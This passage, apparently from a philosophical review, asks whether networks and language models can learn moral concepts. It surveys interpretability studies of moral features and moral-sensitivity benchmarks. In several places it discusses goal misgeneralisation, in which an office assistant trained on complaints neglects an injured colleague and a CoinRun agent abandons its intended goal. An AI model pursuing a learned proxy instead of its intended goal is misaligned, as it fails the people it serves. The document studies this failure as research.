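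One of Tsu's replies in defense of shapelessness, taken from Jay Garfield, is that a learner with limited abilities could only pick up a fairly short and clear pattern, and nobody has produced such a pattern even for games. Tsu says that Jackson and his colleagues need to explain how people could learn a complex pattern that they can't state. Churchland's network provides the outline of an explanation. It could learn to distinguish happy faces without a formula for happiness, and without anyone being able to say in a sentence how its connections do it.

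Tsu also appeals to Eleanor Rosch's research on concepts. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like and not what all birds share. Churchland's prototypes need not support shapelessness, however, because a network that learns prototypes also learns boundaries around them. Everything the network classifies as a bird, including penguins, shares the property of falling inside the boundary, so a pattern still unites these cases, though a complicated one. Typical birds may lie near the middle and penguins near the edge, which could explain the delay.

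A related reply appeals to defaults, which are assumptions that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that being competent with a concept may mean being able to handle such assumptions, even without knowing anything that all its instances share. But a learner who can reliably tell when a default fails must be responding to features of the cases, so we can ask again whether those features form a pattern.

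Tsu's reply on McDowell's behalf is harder to answer. Perhaps the cases are united by how we respond to them rather than by anything in the actions themselves. In traditional Chinese society, Tsu says, people might regard a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents as showing filial piety. An outsider could watch many such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not understand why this was piety. To apply the concept correctly to new cases, he would need to share the way of life that gives it a point, or at least understand that life from the inside.

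This is persuasive about understanding but less so about classification. The outsider fails because he looks for the pattern in the dances alone. If he also learned what parents in that society hope for and what children owe them, he might predict people's verdicts quite well. Those facts may well involve values, but one can describe what people value without calling anything good. A defender of McDowell has to claim that no outsider could predict the insiders' verdicts even with all these facts. Tsu doesn't establish this, and claims only that there needn't be a pattern.

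Tsu's last example is jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so people can apply a word consistently to things that differ a good deal in structure and composition. Tsu dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shared feature. But the description has only two parts and applies to stones that nobody has dug up yet, whereas a list of every piece of jade in the world would be trivial. Anyone who can recognise both minerals can apply the word to new cases, which is the ability Jackson and his colleagues wanted to explain.

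Tsu's strongest point is that calling something a pattern presupposes a measure of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some measures and unlike by others, as are cruel acts. If any measure is allowed, almost any collection has a pattern. The dispute is therefore partly about which similarities are real, and neither side has an uncontroversial way to decide.

Väyrynen accepts much of what motivates shapelessness but doubts that it tells us anything special about morality. Its defenders argue that non-moral descriptions can't fully capture moral concepts, so someone who doesn't understand "cruel" can't reliably go from known instances to new ones. He points out that the same seems true of "painful", which isn't an evaluative word, and of biological terms for bodily structures. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously difficult to define in independent terms. The explanation may just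 be that many concepts, moral or not, can't be defined without using the concept itself.

If Väyrynen is right, the lack of a definition is no special reason to expect machine learning to fail at morality, since a network can be trained to recognise horses without anyone first defining a horse. Moral concepts may still be harder to learn for other reasons, such as disagreement about the right verdicts, but those would require separate arguments.

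### What a successful network would show

Suppose developers trained a network on descriptions of actions in strictly non-moral terms, labeled with competent people's verdicts about cruelty, and found that it agreed with those people about every new case anyone tried. The network would be computing some function of its non-moral input, and all the acts it classified as cruel would share the property of getting a positive output from that function. Since it would have learned the function from a finite number of examples, its success would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view that there is a pattern to learn.

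It would also count against a claim by Debbie Roberts, whom Väyrynen quotes. She finds it implausible that an outsider could mimic insiders' use of a moral concept without engaging with their values. One could fairly reply that a network trained on insiders' verdicts has engaged with those values indirectly, but that would mean conceding that a learner can take in the relevant part of an outlook through examples.

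A network's success would not show that anyone could briefly state the function it computes. The simplified face network has 327,680 connections between its first two layers and 400 between the second and third, so a complete statement of its function would contain 328,080 connection strengths. That statement is in a sense a non-moral description, but nobody could use it to teach a child, justify a verdict or recognize the network's mistakes, as people are supposed to be able to do with an ethical principle.

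McDowell's rejection of codes is therefore ambiguous when applied to networks. If he means only that no one can state a usable set of principles, a successful network would not contradict him. But he also thinks that any code, however subtle, will eventually give the wrong answer if applied mechanically, and a trained network with fixed weights applies its function mechanically. This stronger reading implies that every such network will eventually misjudge cruelty, so a long record of success on varied cases would count against his view.

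Even perfect agreement might not refute shapelessness in the form that Väyrynen discusses, which denies that cruel acts have any real non-moral similarity. A network can draw a very irregular boundary, and if cruel acts fell within it only because people had labelled them cruel, McDowell could say that the network had learned a pattern in our responses rather than in the acts. That would be a reasonable claim about what cruelty is, but it would not affect whether a network can learn to recognise it.

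None of the networks discussed here comes close to meeting this test. Churchland's takes in only light and dark, which are non-moral, but it only recognises emotions. Guarini's gives moral verdicts, but its input includes phrases about defending "the innocent" or making "innocents" suffer. Whoever wrote those phrases had already decided who was innocent, which is partly a moral judgement. The designers had also removed nearly everything irrelevant, so apart from the names Jack and Jill, almost every phrase the network received bore on whether the act was permissible. Guarini's network never faced a task like John's in Blum's example, where he has to pick out a woman's discomfort from all the details of a train carriage.

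### Beyond the sampled cases

Agreement on the cases that someone has tried also leaves open what the network will do with the rest. If a description in Guarini's experiment could contain any combination of the 14 motives and consequences, the number of possible descriptions would be

2 × 2¹⁴ = 32,768

where the first 2 stands for killing and allowing to die, and we ignore the order of the phrases and who does what to whom. Some of these combinations would be odd, but the 326 cases in the training and test sets cover at most about 1% of them. At least 2³²⁴⁴² different ways of sorting all the descriptions into permissible and impermissible agree with every verdict in those two sets. McDowell's pupil, who went wrong only after 1000, had likewise agreed with his teacher on every case so far.

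A network's design and training favour some of these possibilities over others, which is why it can generalise at all. But nothing guarantees that they favour the one people would recognise as correct, and testing the network on cases like those it trained on is a poor way to find out.

Delphi, an early AI system for answering moral questions, extrapolated from the judgements of paid respondents in the United States. According to Nautilus, human raters judged 92.1% of its answers accurate, compared with 52.3% for the language model GPT-3. But its answers were inconsistent when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save others. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* reports that Delphi said no if the killing would save one person, yes if it would save 100, and no again if it would save 101.

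People disagree about whether one may kill to save 100 people, but hardly anyone thinks that saving one more would make the killing wrong. Probably none of Delphi's respondents held the view it had learned about killing and numbers. Three questions to an old system are little evidence about current models, but they show how a system can score well overall and still have learned a function that differs from the concept in cases nobody had checked.

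Goal misgeneralisation can arise from the same gap. An office program that learned to respond to complaints would have matched every verdict in its training records. Its later failure to help the silent colleague would look just like the failure of someone who had learned which acts people call kind without seeing the point of kindness. Such failures are not evidence for McDowell's claim of shapelessness, because they happen whether or not the intended concept has a shape. The CoinRun agent also stopped pursuing the intended goal when conditions changed, and a coin is easy to describe in non-moral terms.

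Shapelessness could still make such failures harder to prevent. A developer who knows that the coin is the goal can generate thousands of levels with the coin in different places and score each one automatically. If no one can state what makes an act cruel, a developer can't automatically generate test cases with correct verdicts. Someone has to think of cases in which an act is cruel without the usual signs, or has the signs without being cruel, and competent people then have to judge each case. This work requires much of the moral perception that the network was supposed to learn.

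Guarini also describes how someone may know that rape and slavery are wrong without having the concept of autonomy (living a self-directed life). When she acquires the concept, the two wrongs suddenly look more alike to her. A network could match human verdicts on both without representing anything like autonomy, because violence and suffering would be enough to identify the cases in its training data. Its lack of the concept might show only when it was tested on a case such as a kindly guardian who never hurts the adult in his care but reads her letters and makes all her decisions for her.

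## Whether language models represent moral features and use them

Looking inside a network might show researchers that it lacks a concept such as autonomy before an unusual case exposes the gap. Four studies from 2026 looked for moral features inside language models, and their findings seem at first to contradict one another. Two report that models represent different moral concerns separately. A third reports "moral indifference", and the fourth finds that the components that contribute to moral answers contribute just as much to answers about manners.

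### Three strengths of evidence

A researcher can give a model the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", check whether it assigns a higher probability to "justified" or "wrong" as the next word, and then look for the components responsible for the difference.

The weakest result a researcher can establish is that a moral feature is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations. The information may still have little effect on behaviour, as in the robots that represented the name of the requested object but kept reaching for the usual one. The researcher learns more if changing a component also changes the answer, because this shows that the model's behaviour depends on that component.

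Even so, she doesn't yet know what the component responds to. The sentence concerns a moral matter, invites a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". The last two properties can occur without the first, since sentences about rude guests and careless campers also invite judgements of conduct, and a sentence about the weather can contain "morally". To show that the component responds to moral content, she has to vary these properties one at a time.

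A component can respond to moral content without affecting behaviour, or affect behaviour without responding specifically to moral content. If a network represents what matters but gives it too little influence, it must have a readable feature that responds to the right content but has only a small effect on behaviour. A feature that is readable only because the prompt contains a moral word wouldn't be evidence of this.

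### Moral texts against neutral ones

Three of the four studies rely on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. These are usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with its violation. Some versions add liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five concerns in 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and half had received further training to follow instructions. For each foundation the researchers assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios, and they added a similar number about breaches of mere convention. They then computed a direction for each foundation:

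v = (mean of h over the foundation's scenarios) − (mean of h over the contrast scenarios)

where h is the activation at the last token of a scenario. Each text's score is how far its activation lies along v.

In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, moral texts scored higher than the conventional baseline, by between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a moral text would outscore a conventional one about 69% of the time at the largest difference and about 55% at the smallest. So the concerns can be detected, but some only faintly. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, chosen from the layers where moral texts scored higher, as they should. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral texts scored lower in 33% of layers.

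Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a foundation's direction to the activations. This changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire, almost in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations. In four models they added only the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each direction, and this had a larger effect than the whole direction in 17 of 20 combinations. Some of these features were quite specific. In one model, the features for care divided into groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

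This shows that changing the directions can change the answers, but not that the model uses them when nobody is steering it. The answers were also ratings on a questionnaire, and agreeing more strongly that compassion matters is different from noticing who needs it. The contrast with convention supports the claim that the directions represent moral content, since a direction that only detected norms in general would not separate moral scenarios from conventional ones. The moral scenarios also did not share a negative tone. On an automatic measure of sentiment, those about loyalty were more positive than those about convention, and those about authority were more negative.

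*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions for different moral foundations by measuring the cosine of the angle between each pair. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, so the cosines would be near 1 if a model had a single detector for all moral content and near 0 if it had six unrelated detectors.

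The study trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on three models from one family, OLMo. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for similar length, grammar and topic. In the main model, the average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes built the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013, which is almost a right angle. The moral directions are therefore distinct but partly aligned.

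A further control shows that the choice of neutral statements can easily create such a common element by accident. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral statements, instead of matching each sentence with its own neutral counterpart, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Those concepts then seemed more closely related than the moral ones, but only because every probe had learned to recognise the same neutral statements.

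Each probe in the main model had 2,049 parameters and learned from only 64 sentences, so many different directions would have separated them. The probes reached perfect accuracy at their best layers, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The directions were fairly stable in the later layers when the study resampled the same pairs, but much less stable across datasets. In the largest model, directions for the same foundation from two independent sets of texts had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Some of that mismatch is noise, because one of the sets had just five scenarios per foundation, but the direction a researcher labels "care" evidently depends a good deal on the sentences used to find it.

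The common element could also be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacked the control that would rule this out. The study also didn't test whether the models' answers depend on the directions, so its evidence concerns only what a probe can detect.

### Degrees of right and wrong

People also distinguish between minor and serious wrongs. In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) tested whether 23 models represent such differences. They used a large collection of everyday actions that crowdworkers had rated from very immoral to very moral. The workers also estimated how many people would agree. Each action's score is the size of its moral rating multiplied by its agreement rating, both as fractions of their maximums. For example, one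 worker rated causing others to lose trust in you as −1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and put agreement at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Because the action concerns loyalty, it gets a betrayal score of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Li and colleagues gave the models each action followed by "is morally" and, in the main analyses, averaged the activations over all the tokens. In the middle layers of most models, typical virtues and the corresponding vices had very similar average activations, with cosines often above 0.5. Li and colleagues also ranked actions by how close they were to the typical case of their category and compared this with the ranking by human scores. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, never exceeded 0.55. Linear probes trained to predict the scores from the activations reached an adjusted R² of at most 0.26. Neither larger models nor models with safety training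 did better.

Li and colleagues measured whether models represent moral differences at all, although the name "moral indifference" suggests that models recognize these differences and don't care about them. If their diagnosis is right, it supports the view that networks never properly learned the relevant features.

Their most dramatic numbers are the least reliable. Ordinary R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The adjusted version is

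R²_adj = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

where n is the number of test examples and d is the number of entries in each activation. The correction exists because a model with many adjustable numbers can fit its own training data by luck. On separate test data, overfitting already lowers ordinary R², so the correction penalises the probe a second time.

The penalty is severe when d is large. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has d = 4,096. Li and colleagues don't state n, but their sample contained 16,315 actions. If they tested the probe on all of them, an adjusted score of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary R² of about 0.45. If they tested it on 5,000, the ordinary R² was about 0.87, which would be excellent.

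In the last layers of one model, the adjusted score fell to −50,000, probably because the probe's training failed. The correction can at worst turn an ordinary R² of 0 into −d, and d is only a few thousand in such models, so the probe's predictions must have been far worse than a constant guess. If so, the score is almost no evidence about what the activations contain, and it doesn't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that the model may discard its moral intuition in those layers.

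The rank correlations don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a weakness. But their targets are noisy, because Li and colleagues kept only items that a single worker had rated. Another worker might well have scored the same action differently, so even an excellent model of severity would have a correlation below 1. It's hard to judge how poor 0.55 is without knowing how well one person's ratings predict another's.

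### Realigning the features

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness in one model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, with 65,536 features, and picked out those that correlated with a single moral category or with a virtue and its opposite. These made up between about 0.2% and 1.7% of the features. The researchers then retrained only these features, so that their activity would follow the human scores, separate virtue from vice and rank worse acts above milder ones. While the model wrote its answers, they moved its activations x part of the way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂:

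x′ = x + 0.1(x̂ − x)

Another language model compared the steered and original answers to 1,000 Chinese prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. With steering at the best layer, it rated the steered answer better for 754 prompts and the original better for 176. Steering at a different layer gave the largest increase in answers with a perfect safety score, from 908 to 953.

This result doesn't establish that better moral representations cause better conduct, because Li and colleagues compare the steered model only with the unsteered one. Most of the reconstruction comes from features that the retraining didn't change, so moving the activations towards any such reconstruction might raise the judge's scores, even without the realignment. Steering with the autoencoder as it was before realignment would test this. The realignment was also modest, leaving the moral features' rank correlation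 with human scores only a little above 0.1 in many layers.

The results at layer 33 give a more specific reason for doubt. Steering there reduced the number of perfect scores from 908 to 848 for safety and from 867 to 777 for emotional nuance. Yet the judge preferred the steered answers by 635 to 277. The judge's instructions define a win as "model B is better", so the steered answer was apparently always shown second. A preference for the second answer could explain part of the result.

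### Moral content or the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed their study to separate moral content from what usually accompanies it. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste or the use of evidence. The control pairs, such as good and bad harvests, don't involve anyone's conduct.

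Five people who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed. The researchers then showed each pair to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ending the text sometimes with "is morally" and sometimes with just "is". They measured a model's verdict by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones.

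The study focuses on attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads, which carry out attention in parallel, each with its own matrices. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase. If the verdict improved, the head carried some of the difference between the phrases. They had picked the ten most important heads in each model using an earlier set of moral pairs, so the new pairs provided a fresh test.

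Comparing raw effects would have been misleading. Suppose that copying one head changes the verdict by 0.06 on a moral pair and by 0.03 on a pair about etiquette. The head looks twice as important for morality. But if the effects of all the heads add up to 0.60 on the first pair and 0.30 on the second, its share is 10% in both. The researchers therefore used

share of head h = |e_h| / Σ|e_k|

where e_h is the effect of head h and the sum covers every head in the model. In one small model, a test on raw effects had marked 442 of 512 heads as having larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral controls. This mostly reflected larger effects across the whole model.

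The ten heads were no more important for morality than for other norms, as measured by their shares. Their average share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times without it. But they mattered a good deal for both kinds of pair. Disabling them removed 23% of the models' preference for the better moral phrase when the word was present, and 28% for the other norms. On moral scenarios from an independent benchmark, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

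The heads may not be specific to norms. When the word "morally" was absent, they had the same share on phrases about winning or losing a village raffle, which involve good or bad luck rather than good or bad behavior.

The sparse-autoencoder features, in contrast, seemed to respond more to a prompt's last word than to its moral content. In one model, features that the researchers had identified as moral had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers swapped the endings, the average rose to 0.096 on neutral prompts that ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 on moral prompts that ended in "typically". On the new pairs, neutral phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, activated these features at 70 to 99% of the moral level when followed by "morally".

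So the heads pass the test of affecting behaviour but fail the test of responding specifically to moral content, and most of the features largely detect words. But the autoencoders captured very little of what changed between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed features that do track content. The importance of the heads also depends on how the model gives its verdict. When models chose between two phrases labelled A and B, disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets of ten in only about half of the models. Liga and colleagues didn't test conversations or actions.

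### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we compare what the studies measured.

| Study | Comparison | Activations used | "Morally" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Moral scenarios and breaches of convention | Last token | No |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral sentences and neutral twins | Average over tokens | No |
| Li and colleagues | Virtues and vices, and their degree | Mainly the average over tokens | Yes |
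| Liga and colleagues | Better and worse phrases, by several standards | Mainly the last token | With and without |

Telling moral sentences from neutral ones is a different task from telling virtue from vice, and judging degrees is harder than either. A program might perfectly separate office messages about injuries from those about printers, yet fail to distinguish messages about someone badly hurt from those about someone only frightened. High accuracy on Reblitz-Richardson's pairs is therefore compatible with low rank correlations in the study by Li and colleagues.

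Averaging over tokens makes opposites look alike. Keeping a promise to a friend and breaking one involve mostly the same words, and the average gives the shared words more weight than the one that differs. By the last token, the model has been able to combine the words. Li and colleagues found that virtues and vices became distinguishable again at the last token in the final layers. But averaging can't fully explain why opposites look alike, because their probes for moral scores did better on averages than on the last token.

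Results also depend on whether the prompt includes the word "morally". In the study by Liga and colleagues, the preference for the better phrase emerged about halfway through the network without the word and about two thirds of the way through with it. With the word, 12 of 14 autoencoders had more features that distinguished moral pairs from other norms than features that distinguished one kind of norm from another, but only 3 did without it. Every prompt that Li and colleagues used ended in "morally", so a feature that only detected the word would have been equally active for all of them and couldn't have correlated with the scores. However, their results may still describe models that the prompt had already cued for morality.

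Two groups disagree about how much later training changes a model's moral representations. Li and colleagues found that base models, instruction-trained models and safety models from the same family looked strikingly similar internally. Yu and colleagues found substantial changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups studied, instruction training made care more distinct from convention and cut the share of layers with reversed directions from 33% to 4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it made all five foundations less distinct. The two groups used different measures, so one may have missed what the other detected, but finding out which would require applying both measures to the same texts.

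The other three studies also don't contradict the finding that models rank degrees of wrongness poorly, mainly because they didn't test it. The finding matters for moral perception because someone who can't tell a scald from a splash of warm water will often help the wrong person first.

Studies of the moral foundations agree more than their headlines suggest. When Li and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson grouped activations without using moral labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. A probe can find a direction for loyalty in a model's activations even if loyalty explains little of their overall variation, as is true of many features that probes can find.

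### What a shared circuit means for silencing

None of these studies discusses McDowell, so any connection with silencing is an inference. If the same attention heads transmit evaluations of cruelty, tents and party manners, moral and prudential considerations may be weighed on a common scale, so a strong enough prudential reason could outweigh a moral one. That would fit the weighing model that McDowell rejected in favour of silencing.

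But the shared heads don't refute silencing, because no pair in the study sets a moral reason against a prudential one. The phrases about tents contain no moral requirement that could silence anything. McDowell's brave man also treats danger as a reason in many situations, so whatever registers danger in him should work normally when courage isn't called for. Silencing could also happen before a consideration reaches the shared heads. The heads would then treat all the considerations they received alike, but the silenced ones would never reach them. And if a model did weigh everything, that might only show that it lacks virtue in McDowell's sense.

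Liga and colleagues' method could test this with phrases that combine two standards. For example, a person might keep or break a promise to visit a sick friend, and the visit might or might not make her miss a holiday. A second set of phrases would leave out the promise. If the model weighs the two considerations, missing the holiday should make visiting look worse by about the same amount in both sets. If the promise silences the other consideration, the holiday should make a difference only where there is no promise. Copying the output of individual heads could then show whether information about the holiday still reaches the shared circuit.

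Reblitz-Richardson studied conflicts between two moral concerns, as when a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for the two concerns accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, even at the best layer. Perhaps the model represents a conflict as more than a combination of the two concerns, but the dilemmas were brief stories and the single-concern sentences were plain statements, so much of the remainder may reflect this difference in style.

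### Knowing that a matter is moral

The models can tell the norms apart, even though the shared heads treat them all alike. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". They compared which of the words for the five standards each model favoured with the human raters' choice. The two matched on 81 to 92% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

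The models represent the category of a norm even when they aren't prompted for it, and this category has a small effect on their verdicts. In the eight smallest models, the researchers used the middle layers to estimate which words the model was likely to produce later. The estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms almost perfectly. The researchers then removed the direction for those words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

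A classifier could identify the standard from the output of the ten shared heads in 83% of cases, and it did exactly as well with the output of ten random heads. The information is present almost everywhere, so being able to read it from a component's output is not evidence of what that component does.

The experiment shows that the label "moral" has little influence on the model's verdict, but not how much influence the child's distress has. Mocking a crying child is wrong because of the child's distress, and a model can respond to that distress without classifying the matter as moral. McDowell's kind person doesn't need the concept of kindness either. This result therefore differs from the example of the office program, which registers the injury itself and hardly acts on it.

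The label should matter more when standards conflict. Interrupting a speaker is rude, but not if you are warning her that her sleeve is on fire. Someone who couldn't tell manners from morals would have trouble ranking the two considerations. It would be more worrying if the label still changed the verdict by only a few per cent in such cases.

Liga and colleagues came closer to a morally relevant feature with what they call twins, which involve the same danger but differ in who bears it. For example, one pair concerns driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin concerns your own seatbelt. Models distinguished good from bad more strongly when other people bore the risk in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. But disabling the neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally. Many of the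 models respond to who is at risk, but the components identified so far explain little of how.

### An experiment on goal misgeneralisation

To connect these methods to goal misgeneralisation, researchers would have to cause it in a model and examine the model before and after training. They could start with a language model that already represents injuries, and confirm this with probes tested on cases that separate injuries from complaints. They would then train it as the office assistant, with a correct reward and the usual misleading records, and test it on the case of the colleague with the burnt hand.

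If the assistant did nothing, the researchers could use the original probe to check whether training had damaged its representation of injury. If the probe still worked, they could copy in activations from a message in which the hand is fine and measure any change in the probability of calling a first-aider. They would need to measure that action because a model might call neglect "wrong" and still do nothing. Little or no change would suggest that the representation of injury had too little influence on the decision, and retraining only the last layer on a few well-chosen cases might fix the problem. If the representation strongly affected the assistant's predictions of complaints but not its decisions to help, the assistant would look more like a system that represents the injury but optimizes for something else.

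The experiment would also need a version without moral content, in which the assistant's job is to repair jammed printers and every jam in the training records comes with a complaint. If the assistant neglected jammed printers that no one complained about in the same way and for the same internal reasons, the failure would not be specific to morality. The test messages in both versions should avoid words such as "harm" and "morally", which might lead the model to detect a problem it would otherwise miss. Researchers could test the view that a network never learned the feature by repeating the procedure with a small network trained only on the office records, since a language model's training data already includes many descriptions of injuries.

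None of the four studies trained a model on a moral feature and its proxy together and then separated the two. Reblitz-Richardson followed one model's moral directions through 37 saved versions from early in its training, and Li and colleagues changed a model's features directly. The work on emergent misalignment compared models before and after training, but its training examples were of bad conduct, so the reward was not correct in the way goal misgeneralisation requires.

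## Whether models notice moral features that nobody has pointed out

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out morally relevant features from a description that does not flag them. A phrase about mocking a crying child, followed by "is morally", barely tests this ability, because the researcher has already picked out the child's distress and shown that she wants a moral judgement. Blum's John had no such help on the train, and an office program reading a day's messages wouldn't have it either, so both need moral sensitivity.

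### How a test case does the noticing

Most written test cases look something like this:

> Dana has badly burned her hand at work and is hiding the pain because she is afraid of losing her job. Her colleague Sam has promised to keep her secret. Should Sam break his promise to get her medical help, or respect her wishes?

The same situation might reach Sam, or a program, more like this:

> Sam got back from lunch at ten past one. The blinds were knocking against the open window. Dana had moved her mouse to the left of the keyboard and was entering the quarterly figures with one hand, so they would be late again. She asked Sam to bring her coffee in from the kitchen and not to mention the kettle to anyone, and he said he wouldn't. The printer had run out of toner. What should Sam do next?

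Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call the first style "pre-highlighted" and list five ways writers produce it. Writers include only the details that obviously matter, describe them in loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and frame the story as a dilemma, often with two options. They leave out eye-catching but irrelevant details such as the weather, and they benefit from readers' expectation that people mention only what is relevant.

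The second version avoids the first four, but no written case can entirely avoid the last. A reader who knows that someone wrote the story will wonder why it mentions the mouse. A model trained on many detective stories might find the injury in the same way, even if it is bad at noticing injuries in real office records.

Pre-highlighting, or pointing out the morally relevant features of a case in advance, matters because so much testing relies on it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's, and so may miss skills that models need in real use.

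### People against six models

Kilov and colleagues ran one experiment on pre-highlighted cases and another on cases closer to the second style. For the first, they took 12 vignettes from published collections. In one vignette, a technology reviewer finds that a company's product may be harmful and must either criticise it or keep quiet to stay on good terms with the company.

Six language models and 22 people recruited online answered the same questions about the cases. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 raters compared answers in pairs, judging separately which was better at identifying the salient features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and spotting missing information.

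The researchers calculated scores from these choices using the same kind of formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents. They set the human answers' score at 0, so a model with a positive score beat those answers more often than not.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, based on unpublished stories, with the loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The story mentions the warm day, the recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's build. It never uses the word "neglect", but it describes three thin children in threadbare clothes, who try to hug him, and floors covered in boxes and bags. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him to keep it to himself.

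This time 586 raters compared the answers, which included a set from professional philosophers. On identifying the salient features, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek Chat | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
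| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

In the first experiment, no model did worse than people on any of the five questions, and GPT-4o did better on four. In the second, three models did worse than people at identifying features, and three did not differ from them. The gaps are modest. A score of +0.33 means that raters preferred the model's answer about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means about 41%.

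In the second experiment, the models had trouble mostly with the early steps. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features (−0.34 and −0.17), but no model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini did better than people at spotting missing information. Blum's distinction between perceiving and judging allows for this pattern, in which a model reasons adequately about what it notices but notices too little. The weighting scores add less evidence than they seem to, because nobody can correctly weight a feature they haven't listed.

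### What else could explain the reversal

Kilov and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the new cases not highlighting their moral features, but they did not test any case both with and without highlighting. The new cases were also unpublished, so the models could not have been trained on them, whereas they may have been trained on the old ones. Different people wrote the human answers, and most of the raters lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. Any of these changes could have affected the scores.

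The human answers were also better than typical ones. The researchers collected several for each case and kept the best, favouring extensive and persuasive moral justifications, but used each model's first answer. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their shortfall in the second less serious. It doesn't explain the change between the two experiments, since the researchers selected the human answers this way in both.

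The paper acknowledges that raters may have responded to style as well as substance. They also agreed with one another less than the reported figures suggest. In the second experiment, the more popular answer in each pair got 73% of the votes on average, but it would get about 64% if eight raters chose at random, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance.

The philosophers' answers were rated no higher than lay people's on any question. Murdoch might have expected this, since studying ethical theory doesn't train a person's attention. Or the philosophers' answers may have been better in ways the raters didn't recognise, which would make the ratings a poor measure of the models too.

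GPT-4o, one of the models that did about as well as people, helped to rewrite the new cases, which might have given it an advantage. Some of the rewritten cases still state morally relevant features outright. One says that a facial recognition system could help governments track political dissidents, just before an unemployed engineer decides whether to work on it. In both experiments, the instructions also asked for "morally relevant features", which indicated that there was something moral to find.

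### A thousand noisy cases

All six models date from early 2025 or before. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.4 write short cases covering many kinds of moral concern, and kept 1,000. They asked each model for the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again with added noise, which was either a set of irrelevant details, an unrelated chat, or a short story placed before the case. The stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026).

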